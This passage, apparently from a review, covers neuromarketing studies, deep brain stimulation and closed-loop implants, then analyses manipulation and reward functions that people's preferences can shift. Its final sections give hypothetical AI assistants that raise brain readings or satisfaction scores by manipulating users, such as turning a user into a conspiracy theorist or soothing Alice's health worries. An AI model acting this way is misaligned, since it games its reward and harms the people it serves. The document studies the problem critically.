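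In *Does Taste Matter?*, Kühn and Gallinat (2013) mixed equal parts of Coca-Cola, Pepsi and a lesser-known cola, then served the mixture under four brand names. People preferred it under the two famous names, and their left ventral striatum responded more strongly to it. The brain effect was larger in people who rarely drank cola, perhaps because they relied more on the brand. The results for the medial orbitofrontal cortex are less clear. Kühn and Gallinat report that its activity was more strongly linked to liking for the less famous brands, while Motoki and Suzuki describe the link as stronger for the famous ones.

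The Coke label in McClure's experiment correctly identified the drink, and it changed the experience through memories and associations people already had, many presumably from advertising. Other labels help people act on facts they might have missed. In an experiment by Enax and colleagues, described by Motoki and Suzuki, some food labels gave nutritional information as plain text and others gave the same information with red and green color codes. The colors increased what people would pay for healthy foods, and vmPFC activity tracked what they would pay under both kinds of label. A vmPFC decoder could therefore give a higher reading because a label informed someone, reminded them of a brand or gave them a false price.

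### Forecasting which campaigns will work

Marketers also use brain responses to choose between campaigns. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Emily Falk, Elliot Berkman and Matthew Lieberman tested advertisements from three television campaigns for a US telephone line that helps smokers quit. They scanned the brains of 31 heavy smokers in Los Angeles who strongly wanted to stop, according to the University of Oregon's *A few individual brains may predict the behaviors of larger populations*. The smokers also predicted how well each campaign would work. The researchers then compared calls to the line in the month before and the month after each campaign started.

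Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was associated with the change in calls, but the smokers' own predictions were not. This is weak evidence on its own, because a random ranking of three campaigns would be right one time in six. Technology Networks' *Brain imaging can predict the success of large public health campaigns* reports that Falk and colleagues later scanned 50 smokers and used the results to predict the outcome of an email campaign sent to 800,000 people.

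In a broader comparison, Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) measured responses to 37 television advertisements using surveys, tests of unconscious associations, eye tracking, bodily responses such as heart rate, EEG and fMRI. They also estimated each advertisement's elasticity, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when advertising rises by 1%. Of all the methods, fMRI explained the most variation in elasticity beyond what surveys explained, and activity in the ventral striatum was the strongest predictor.

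Kühn, Strelow and Gallinat (2016) forecast supermarket sales of chocolates placed near different advertisements, and Scholz and colleagues (2017) forecast how often people would share news articles online.

| What people saw | People scanned | Number of items | Region whose activity forecast the outcome | Did people's own answers forecast it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit-line advertisements | 31 | 10, in 3 campaigns | Medial prefrontal cortex | No |
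| Television advertisements | 33 | 37 | Nucleus accumbens | Yes |
| Chocolate advertisements | 18 | 6 | Several regions combined | No |
| News articles | 41 | 80 | Nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex combined | Yes |

The brain region that forecasts an advertisement's success differs from one study to the next. Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, did not forecast calls to the quit line, and medial prefrontal activity did not forecast the success of the television advertisements. This may be because an appeal to quit smoking works by seeming personally relevant, while a snack advertisement works by arousing excitement. But researchers who can check several regions against a handful of advertisements also have a fair chance of finding a match by luck.

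Repeating an experiment helps rule out such luck. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) scanned 34 people as they decided whether to invest in real stocks. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the direction of the next day's price, while activity in the anterior insula forecast reversals. They then preregistered their plan and repeated the experiment with 39 new people and different stocks. The abstract reports that the insula forecast reversals again, but does not report a repeat of the accumbens result.

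These studies all test forecasts, so they don't show whether a company would sell more by choosing campaigns based on brain responses. A company could test this by running the advertisement with the strongest brain response in some randomly chosen towns and the one with the best survey ratings in others, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. Based on the forecasts, the brain-selected advertisement would probably do somewhat better in some markets, though how much better is unknown.

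### Finding, improving and presenting

A restaurant that wants customers to respond more strongly to its curry could use brain recordings in three ways:

| Use | What the restaurant does |
|---|---|
| Finding what people already want | Scans people as they taste three existing curries, and sells the favorite |
| Improving the product | Changes the recipe until the response rises |
| Changing only the presentation | Keeps the recipe, and changes the name, price or photograph until the response rises |

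Any of these could produce a higher reading. Suppose a decoder of overall value gives the old curry a 5, and either a better recipe or a more expensive-looking menu raises the score to 6. The score alone doesn't show which change raised it. The restaurant can find out by changing one thing at a time, or by having people taste both recipes without seeing the menu. Ratings would work almost as well as brain scans here, because the evidence comes from the design of the test.

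A decoder that covers more of the brain might do better. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* describes an experiment with wines that differed in alcohol content but were equally pleasant. Activity differed between the wines in the right insula and the cerebellum, but not in the OFC. Motoki and Suzuki suggest that the brain represents the nutrients and flavors of food mainly in the lateral OFC, and information such as brands and labels in more varied regions, before the vmPFC combines everything into one value. In principle, engineers could use these differences to estimate how much of a response comes from the food. But memory regions respond to many things besides brands, and the brain could respond the same way to a false price label as to an accurate one.

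Even a real change to the product may not benefit the buyer. Motoki and Suzuki cite evidence that people value foods containing both fat and carbohydrate more than the sum of the value each adds on its own, which may help explain why people overeat foods like french fries. A restaurant that adjusted its recipes to raise the value signal might end up serving more foods that combine the two.

The brain response also does not show whose purpose a message serves. Falk's participants wanted to quit smoking, so an advertisement that got them to call the quit line helped them do what they wanted. A tobacco company could use the same method to find the advertisement most likely to make them relapse. Zhu similarly contrasts public bodies, which use fMRI and EEG to find messages that engage self-control, with companies, which use them to maximize reward-related activity.

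### The industry's claims and the search for harm

Supporters of neuromarketing say that people's wish to look good and their limited insight into themselves affect surveys more than they affect brain measurements. The quit-line and chocolate results fit this claim, as does the 2017 crowdfunding study, in which volunteers' brain activity forecast funding better than their own choices did. But people's answers were useful in the two larger studies in the table, so the evidence supports adding brain data to surveys more than it supports replacing surveys.

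Angelika Dimoka, one of Venkatraman's co-authors, made a stronger claim in WHYY's *Like chocolate and beauty, good ads light up your brain*, saying that the brain measure could double the prediction from traditional surveys. *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of the field, describes the same results more modestly, with surveys having the strongest effect and ventral striatum activity improving the prediction further. Both can be true if the scan added about as much as the surveys had already explained. With only 37 advertisements, though, any estimate of that gain is imprecise.

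The industry also had a stake in this research. The Advertising Research Foundation and six corporate sponsors paid for Venkatraman's study, and the sponsors supplied the advertisements and sales data. Brian Knutson and Alexander Genevsky, who ran several of the main neuroforecasting experiments, have consulted for the neuroscience center at Ipsos, a market research company. These ties make independent replications more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

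The evidence for cheaper sensors is weaker. In *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, 26 people looked at ten banner advertisements from a food retailer. A combination of two EEG measures and three eye-tracking measures explained how long internet users stayed on the retailer's website better than any single measure did. But a model that fits five measures to ten advertisements would explain about 56% of the variation on average even if the measures were random numbers. Time on a website is also only an indirect measure of whether people buy something, and an even less direct measure of whether they are glad they bought it.

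There seems to be no documented case of an advertising campaign harming people because a company had selected it by brain response. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely publish their internal tests, and if an ad led someone to overeat or overspend, it would be hard to tell whether brain data had made the ad more persuasive.

An experiment by Ng and colleagues suggests how selecting for brain responses could cause harm. They gave women identical milkshakes labeled "regular" or "low-fat". Obese women had a stronger vmPFC response to the "regular" label than women of normal weight did. A company that chose labels by vmPFC response would therefore be most likely to pick "regular" for obese women, who might most want to avoid it.

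### Predicting the response without a scan

Having to scan people has limited how many advertisements marketers can test. Models that predict brain activity from video, audio or text could remove that limit. Meta's TRIBE, which Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues described in 2025, predicts fMRI responses to films from their images, sound and dialogue. It won that year's Algonauts competition, in which teams predicted brain responses to films their models had not seen. Meta released a second version in 2026, trained on brain recordings from hundreds of people. Researchers have also connected such models to image and video generators, as in the *NEvo* experiments.

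An advertiser who used these models to search for strong responses might end up with vivid faces and surprising sentences, as in the earlier experiments. These could attract attention without making anyone want the product. Some companies already sell software that predicts where people will look in an advertisement, but where someone looks indicates attention, not value. No published field test seems to show that using predicted brain responses to select or generate advertisements increases a company's sales.

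Large online platforms may have little need for such predictions, because they can fit a model directly to clicks, viewing time or purchases from millions of people, which are closer to what they want to increase. Predicted brain responses would be most useful to a seller with a new product and no sales data. Zhu warns that systems built to maximize engagement could lead people to consume too much content that is rewarding at first but harmful later, and that an AI system that maximized activity in the striatum could do the same.

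They would also allow a much wider search. If readings are normally distributed, the highest of 37 is typically about 2.1 standard deviations above average, while the highest of a million is about 4.9 above. The neuromarketing studies tested selection only on the smaller scale, so they don't rule out failures that a wider search can cause.

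## What brain stimulation shows about driving reward circuits directly

An implanted electrode acts directly on the brain's reward circuits, which advertisers can reach only through the senses. Researchers can therefore use one to raise activity in a reward circuit while the rest of a person's life stays the same. They have done this in animals since the 1950s and began doing it in a small number of patients soon afterwards.

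### Rats and patients who could stimulate themselves

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to send a brief current through them. Rats with electrodes in certain places, such as the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some spent their only daily feeding period pressing the lever instead of eating, until they starved.

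This is literal wireheading, since the rats got the current that stood in for a reward and went without the food. Pressing a lever shows that a rat wants the current again, but it doesn't show that the rat enjoys it. Many scientists missed this distinction and thought Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centers.

People can explain why they stimulate their own brains. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave two patients devices with buttons wired to different brain sites. He reported in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One man, who had narcolepsy, used the current to stay awake. The other, who had epilepsy, said the button for the septal area felt good, but he most often pressed the one for a site in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. That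 button irritated him, but he kept pressing it because he felt he was about to recover a memory. Ranking the buttons by how often he pressed them would have put the irritating one first.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The current gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She sometimes begged her family to keep the device away from her, then soon demanded it back.

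During stimulation she became weak on her left side, her verbal abilities got worse, and her cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. Yet the current also corrected the unusually low glucose use on the right side of her brain, which would have looked like an improvement. The electrode was in a part of the thalamus that handles touch and pain, so compulsive stimulation does not require an electrode in one of the usual reward regions.

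These three patients were unusual and seriously ill, and nobody knows how many others with the same electrodes would have behaved like them. Heath's patients were also describing their feelings to the doctor running the experiment.

Some of the early work was also unethical. Heath's team put electrodes into psychiatric patients with little evidence that the patients would benefit, and under standards of consent that no ethics committee would accept now. In 1972 he and a colleague reported using septal stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual, and they arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute as part of the experiment. The man pressed the stimulation button more than a thousand times in one three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. The goal of changing his sexuality came from the prejudices of the time, and his strong response to the stimulation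 did not justify it.

### Two patients who felt happy

Doctors use deep brain stimulation mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Surgeons implant thin electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered pulse generator, and clinicians adjust the current afterwards. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 of these devices. A small share went to people with psychiatric disorders, and two of those patients raised the question of how happy a device should make someone.

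In 2012, ethicists discussed the case of a German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When his doctor tried different voltages, a moderate one eased his anxiety and a higher one made him very happy. At the highest, the happiness was overwhelming and the anxiety came back. They settled on a moderate setting. The next day he asked the doctor to raise the voltage a little because he wanted to be happier over the coming weeks, and the doctor refused.

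The other was a young woman with OCD, whom Schermer (2011) discusses in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*. Stimulation did not reduce her compulsions, but at one setting she suddenly felt very happy and asked her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to leave it there. He told her his job was to rid her of her complaints, "not to make you happy", and turned the device off.

An assistant that maximized a measure of pleasure would have granted both requests. It might have increased the man's stimulation more than he wanted, since he asked for a bit more happiness and had already found the top setting too much. A small increase in stimulation can turn a good mood into mania.

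### Who should set the level

Denys argued that it would be dangerous for doctors to start trading in happiness. Schermer thinks this depends on what health is. If it means functioning normally for a member of the species, cheering up a patient who still has all her compulsions is not treatment. But the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt defines health as being able to achieve one's vital goals, and happiness could easily be one of those. His definition has the awkward result that an athlete whose vital goal is to excel at the high jump is unhealthy if she can't jump high enough.

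Schermer concludes that the goals of medicine leave doctors some discretion, and gives more practical reasons for restraint. Surgeons' time is scarce, and patients in worse condition need it. Doctors have no special training in how people should live. These are good reasons for a neurosurgeon, but they would apply much less to an AI assistant, which could serve everyone at once and whose whole job is to help with ordinary life.

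Schermer doubts that the woman was better off with the device on, because it made her happy although nothing in her life had improved, and her compulsions could still keep her from having a job or close relationships. A hedonist would say she was better off if she really felt better. Schermer instead prefers the philosopher Wayne Sumner's theory that people's lives go well if they are satisfied with them, know the facts, and judge by values that are their own. By that standard, Schermer thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that the stimulation improved her life. But if the only alternative was to be disabled and miserable, she might sensibly prefer to be disabled and happy, and it would be paternalistic to overrule her.

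"Unlikely" seems too strong. The woman knew her symptoms had not improved and still asked to keep the setting, which is at least some evidence that she would have endorsed it on reflection.

However, the stimulation may have caused the request. Some philosophers hold that a change in someone's outlook is authentic if they understand how it came about and approve of it afterwards. Others require approval beforehand. Schermer leans toward the first view, and adds that the patient's approval with the device both on and off would be reassuring but not necessary.

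Approval afterwards is too weak a test for a device that acts on mood, because a person who feels good enough may approve of almost anything. An AI assistant that controlled the current could win approval by turning it up. Asking the person both with and without stimulation is better, but the answers can conflict. Portenoy's patient asked for the device to be taken away at some times and returned at others, and someone had to decide which request to follow.

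Schermer adds that a doctor need not grant even a fully competent request, and thinks Denys was probably justified. None of these arguments shows that it is always wrong to lift someone's mood with an electrode. The practical objections to doing this in healthy people are stronger. Brain surgery can do severe harm and is expensive, and there is no good evidence that healthy people would benefit.

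### A device that interrupts craving

Most deep brain stimulators run continuously at a fixed setting. A closed-loop stimulator records brain activity and switches on or adjusts its settings in response, which makes it the nearest medical equivalent of an AI assistant that acts on brain readings.

Shivacharan, Rolle and colleagues (2022), in *Pilot study of responsive nucleus accumbens deep brain stimulation for loss-of-control eating*, tried this with two women who had binge eating disorder and severe obesity. Both had lost a lot of weight after stomach surgery and then regained most or all of it. The trial went through these steps:

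1. **Provoke a binge.** With electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, each woman ate ordinary meals in the laboratory. Later a psychiatrist deliberately lowered her mood, and she was offered a 5,000-calorie buffet of her favorite foods. In the two seconds before a bite at the buffet, slow electrical rhythms in the left accumbens (2 to 8 cycles a second) grew stronger. They did not do so before bites of an ordinary meal.
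2. **Check the signal at home.** The women swiped a magnet over the implant to save a recording whenever they had a craving, and again when they felt relaxed. They also rated their hunger. The slow rhythm was strongest when they craved food without being hungry.
3. **Set a trigger.** Every two seconds, the device compared the latest activity with the average over the past two minutes. It responded only if activity on both sides of the brain had jumped at the same moment.
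4. **Respond.** The device sent two five-second bursts of rapid pulses into the accumbens.
5. **Cap the dose.** The device could respond at most 700 times a day, or about 117 minutes of stimulation, and only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.

In symbols, the device responded when:

A(last 2 seconds) > (1 + θ) · A(last 2 minutes)

Here A is the strength of the recorded activity, and the researchers set θ between 0.63 and 1. If the two-minute average was 10 and θ was 0.63, a reading above 16.3 would set off the device. They used a moving average because the same slow rhythm appears in sleep. When the rhythm continues for a long time, the average rises and raises the threshold, so sleep is less likely to set off the device as if it were a craving.

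| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45 | 56 |
| Increase in the slow rhythm before a bite at the buffet | 2.4 decibels | 5.6 decibels |
| Increase before a bite of an ordinary meal | 0.6 decibels | 0.3 decibels |
| Change in loss-of-control eating after six months | 80% less often | 87% less often |
| Change in weight after six months | −5.9 kg | −8.2 kg |

By then, the second patient no longer met the criteria for binge eating disorder. Both women said they felt more in control around food, although the researchers had not given them a diet.

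These results are encouraging, but the test was very weak. It had two patients and no comparison group, and for most of the stimulation phase both women knew the device was on. The signal was also imprecise. The device responded about 400 times a day, while the women had been losing control of their eating only about four or five times a week. Even if it prevented many binges, most of the bursts must have come at other times. That was acceptable because the women tolerated the bursts well and had no serious side effects. False alarms would matter more if an AI assistant acted on each one, for example by canceling the person's dinner.

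### When the craving signal came back

A third woman in the same trial provided an accidental test of the signal. She was taking tirzepatide, a diabetes drug that also reduces appetite, and her doctors had raised the dose before her operation. Choi, Nho and colleagues, in *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide* (2025), followed her for seven months after surgery, with the stimulation still off.

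| Months after surgery | Episodes of severe preoccupation with food | Slow rhythm in the accumbens during episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 5 | No stronger than when she was relaxed |
| 5 to 7 | 11 | Clearly stronger on both sides |

The preoccupation returned even though she was on the maximum dose. The signal had returned first, about seven weeks earlier in one analysis. If this pattern holds in other patients, doctors could use the signal as an early warning that a treatment is wearing off. In the first two women, the signal during cravings had faded after months of stimulation, and they too reported fewer episodes.

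This result comes from one patient without a control, and the early lull may have been due to recovery from surgery rather than the drug. Only ten recordings of her episodes were usable. The researchers also changed which cravings they counted. In 2022 they counted only cravings without hunger, to separate the desire for food from the need for it, but in 2025 they counted every strong craving because they considered the two hard to separate. The same rhythm therefore corresponded to a slightly different state in each paper.

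Suppose engineers had built the meal-choosing assistant around this rhythm, on the theory that anticipating food shows how much someone values it. The buffet would have scored far higher than an ordinary lunch, so the assistant would have kept offering buffets. The doctors treated the same activity as a warning sign and tried to stop it. They knew from the women, not from the recording, that these cravings were unwanted. The women had tried diets, support groups, medication and surgery to escape them.

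The comparison is loose because most human studies measure the value signal with fMRI, while the implant detects this rhythm in voltage recordings. These trials did not test whether the two measures rise together. The effect of the bursts is also unclear. High-frequency stimulation can excite some neurons and suppress others, and one theory is that it mainly disrupts the flow of information through a region.

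Suppressing a signal can go wrong in the same way as raising one. An AI system told only to keep this slow rhythm weak could keep the patient awake, since the rhythm is strong in sleep. The implant couldn't do anything so harmful because it could only send short bursts of stimulation. The doctors also judged it by binges and weight rather than by the rhythm.

### Closed-loop treatment of depression

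Depression is harder to treat this way because no known brain signal marks it in everyone. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for one in a single patient. She was a 36-year-old woman whose depression had begun in childhood and had not responded to drugs or electroconvulsive therapy.

For ten days, the patient had ten temporary electrodes in her brain, including in the orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala. She rated her symptoms hundreds of times while the team recorded her brain activity and stimulated different places. Fast activity in the amygdala was stronger when she felt worse. Stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, the area around the nucleus accumbens, made her feel better. Surgeons then implanted a permanent device that monitored the amygdala and, when it detected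 the activity linked to worse symptoms, stimulated the ventral capsule and ventral striatum for six seconds.

Her depression score fell from 33 to 14, on a standard scale that runs to 60, within 12 days of treatment. Some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The amygdala pattern appeared about 468 times a day, but the team capped stimulation at 300 times a day, or 30 minutes in total, to protect her sleep.

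The patient preferred the site that the team chose for treatment and described stimulation there as pleasurable and energizing. But the team used 1 milliamp, which she could not feel, rather than looking for the most pleasurable dose. At 2 milliamps, or with different contacts on the electrode, she noticed the current, and on some trials her symptoms improved less or got worse.

The improvement could partly reflect expectations, because this was one patient and the clinicians sometimes knew which setting was on. Larger trials of ordinary, continuous stimulation show that this is a serious concern in depression. In *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarize the two trials that compared real stimulation with a sham, in which the device is implanted but switched off.

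| Where the current went | Patients | Compared with a sham? | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral capsule and ventral striatum | 29 | Yes | 20%, against 14% with the sham |
| Subcallosal cingulate, a mood-related area | 90 | Yes | 20%, against 17% with the sham |
| Nucleus accumbens and a neighboring area (Wang and colleagues) | 26 | Not in this phase | 50% |
| Sites chosen for each patient (DeepAxtiv) | 6 | No | 100% |

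The difference was not statistically clear in either sham-controlled trial. Krystal and colleagues suggest that the treatment failed because every patient was stimulated at the same target, and because improvement took weeks, so doctors couldn't adjust the dose by its effect. They may be right, but the table also fits the simpler explanation that patients and doctors see more improvement when they know the device is on.

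That matters for interpreting the two newer studies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers predict therapeutic outcomes*, found that half of their patients responded to continuous stimulation and 35% reached remission. Quality of life improved and disability fell. But scores for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure or interest, did not clearly improve once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Some patients seem to have become less depressed without gaining much pleasure, although the electrodes reached the nucleus accumbens. Researchers who judged the device by pleasure alone might have missed this benefit.

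A team at Zhejiang University in China unveiled DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop system, in November 2026. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients responded and five reached remission, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks. The team ran the study itself, without a control group, and has not published a paper. The team's leader founded the company that plans to begin registration trials in 2027.

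Some patients stay well for years. De Quevedo (2025), in *Long-Term Success with Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, reports relief lasting up to five years in many of ten patients in Houston, and Fleeting and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 172 patients who had lasting improvement over a similar period. Spontaneous recovery is uncommon in people this ill, so these results are some evidence that the treatment works. However, Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026), in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, still class it as investigational and call for placebo-controlled trials.

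There is even less evidence for closed-loop treatment. *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, a 2025 overview, found only five psychiatric studies, each with one to five participants. A closed-loop device did outperform a sham in a small double-blind test, but that test was for chronic pain. Hoodline (2026) reports that five people received the permanent implant.

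The trial that Scangos's patient joined should eventually give better evidence on whether the brain reading helps in treating depression. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes the trial's last stage, which compares closed-loop stimulation with bursts on a fixed schedule, without telling patients which they are getting. If the fixed schedule worked equally well, the brain reading would add nothing. DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression*, a copy of the trial's public record, lists the trial as still recruiting, with 12 participants planned and main results not expected before 2030.

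### Treating to a range

Closed-loop devices for Parkinson's disease are further along, and doctors have used them in routine care since 2025. They track the beta rhythm, 13 to 30 cycles a second, in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. A strong beta rhythm is associated with stiffness and slowness, and stimulation weakens the rhythm. But too much stimulation can cause involuntary movements, so doctors don't try to make the rhythm as weak as possible.

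One version of the device uses an upper and a lower bound. Suppose a clinician sets them at 60 and 40:

| Beta reading | What the device does | What a device that minimized beta would do |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Raises the current | Raises the current |
| 50 | Leaves it alone | Raises the current |
| 30 | Lowers the current | Raises the current |

The two devices behave differently only once the symptom is under control, so a short trial on very ill patients might not reveal which rule a device was following. In the main international trial, patients had more hours of good movement each day with the two-bound version than with continuous stimulation, though they knew which treatment they were getting. The two-bound version also used about 15% less electrical energy.

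A range removes the incentive to seek extreme readings, but someone has to set the bounds correctly and keep them correct. Fleeting and colleagues describe one patient whose beta rhythm drifted outside its bounds over 60 days, for unknown reasons, which made the device set the current wrongly. In a study of eight patients, clinicians needed seven sessions on average to get the settings right. They judged the result by asking patients about their movement and overall well-being in daily life. Well-being improved, and six of the eight kept the adaptive mode.

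Whether a circuit should be more or less active can also differ between people. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results suggesting that stimulating sites connected to one depression-related circuit relieved symptoms in very depressed patients but caused depression in patients who had not been depressed before. An assistant that learned from the first group to increase the circuit's activity would harm the second.

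Researchers have also begun to use closed-loop stimulation to influence decisions. In another experiment in the same proceedings, nine people with Parkinson's disease played a betting card game while a device monitored a slow rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus that goes with risky choices. Whenever the rhythm rose well above its resting level, the device delivered current for one second, and the players became more cautious. A decoder fitted to their bets would have recorded a change in what they valued. Whether the change was good for them depends on whether they had wanted to take fewer risks, which can't be determined from the rhythm or the bets.

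## Whether success could be told apart from manipulation or wireheading

The researchers knew why players in the card game had become more cautious, because they had programmed the current. Someone who saw only the bets could have blamed bad cards, a rumor about the odds or a new dislike of risk. An assistant's developers would have the same difficulty explaining any rise in a user's reading.

### Five causes of one rise

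Suppose an assistant has been choosing a user's dinners, and the average reading goes from 6 to 8 over a month. At least five things could have happened:

- The dinners got better.
- The user came to believe something false about them, such as that a $5 wine cost $45.
- The user's preferences changed, perhaps because the assistant sent pictures of fried food every afternoon.
- Something acted directly on the user's brain, such as a stimulant or an electric current.
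- The decoder began to give higher numbers for the same brain activity.

As a causal diagram, with each arrow meaning "affects", the five look like this:

assistant → dinner → brain activity → reading
assistant → beliefs → brain activity → reading
assistant → preferences → brain activity → reading
assistant → brain activity → reading
assistant → decoder → reading

The first four causes all change the brain activity that the sensor reads. A second headset and decoder, kept out of the assistant's reach, could therefore expose the fifth cause but might show the same rise for any of the others. If the effects simply added up, the reading would be the sum of five unknowns, and an increase of 2 in any of them would raise it from 6 to 8. Another month of readings would not help, because all five could have changed again. The developers would have to measure something else or change one thing at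 a time.

Even if researchers identified what caused a reading to rise, they would still need to know whether the cause was objectionable. People's readings can rise because they learned something true, acquired a taste for vegetables or had treatment for depression. A definition of manipulation ought to separate these cases from objectionable ones.

### Four definitions of manipulation

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the main proposals and raises problems for most of them.

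One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but it leaves out most everyday manipulation. If Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plans, she can still think them over, and her guilt is one of the things she weighs. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, but that includes too much, such as showing someone a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs or wearing a good suit to an interview.

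Others define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition excludes open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that it also risks including too much. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the behavior of many AI systems may already count as covert because people don't understand how the systems work or how they influence people. Under this definition, even an honest dinner recommendation from such a system would be manipulative. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation, not a requirement.

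*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, defines manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. This definition seems too broad, because it could include an assistant that leaves cookies off the shopping list when a user who can't resist them asks it to. The assistant takes advantage of the user's reluctance to go out and buy some, but it does so openly and at the user's request. The definition also misses a plain lie to a sensible person, since believing a travel agent who falsely says the flight is booked is hardly a weakness. The philosopher Joel Rudinow covered such lies by adding deception as a second kind of manipulation, but this doesn't explain what the two kinds have in common.

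Under the fourth definition, influence is manipulation if the person would reject it on learning of it. This resembles a test by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who asked whether an influence is deceptive and contrary to the person's presumed will. Its appeal is that developers could try it out by telling the user everything and asking. But it misses manipulation that the person later welcomes. For example, if Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, a friend might manipulate her into staying away, and she may be grateful when she finds out.

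An AI's influence on a person can also cause her to approve of that influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and the assistant has learned that soothing her health worries raises it more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is pleased with the assistant, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

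The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation can't be defined by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, and that cases only resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. If he is right, developers can't write one rule that forbids all manipulation. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on results, banning AI that works subliminally or exploits people's weaknesses only where it causes serious harm or probably would. Someone then has to decide what counts as harm, which the brain measurements were supposed to help determine.

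### When changing the person pays

Carroll and colleagues put Alice's problem into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, a fixed reward function R scores what happens at each step. In their version, the score also depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. One possible goal is to maximize the total of the scores that the person would give at each moment:

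total = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is the AI's action, and θ_t is the person's cognitive state, all at time t. An assistant that adds up brain readings as they arrive has a goal of this kind, because each reading depends on the user's cognitive state when it is taken.

Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he goes back to normal. Bob's scores for each day are:

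| | AI shows nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he normally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten days, leaving Bob alone scores 10 a day, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Changing Bob scores eight times as high as leaving him alone over the ten days, but it moves ahead only on the third day. After two days, leaving him alone has scored 20 and changing him has scored 0, so a two-day trial would not reveal the problem.

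The result depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose preferences score all ten days | AI shows nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob's at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues compare the first row to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and the last row to ordinary RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he recovered. The rule can also make people miserable. Another character, Derek, badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

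Making the AI plan only a day or two ahead would spare Bob, but it would not prevent every kind of bad influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but damages trust later, so a shortsighted system chooses it even when a farsighted one might avoid it.

The most important example for brain readings is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but if it does, she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only these numbers can do both. Telling the two cases apart would require information from outside the readings, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy.

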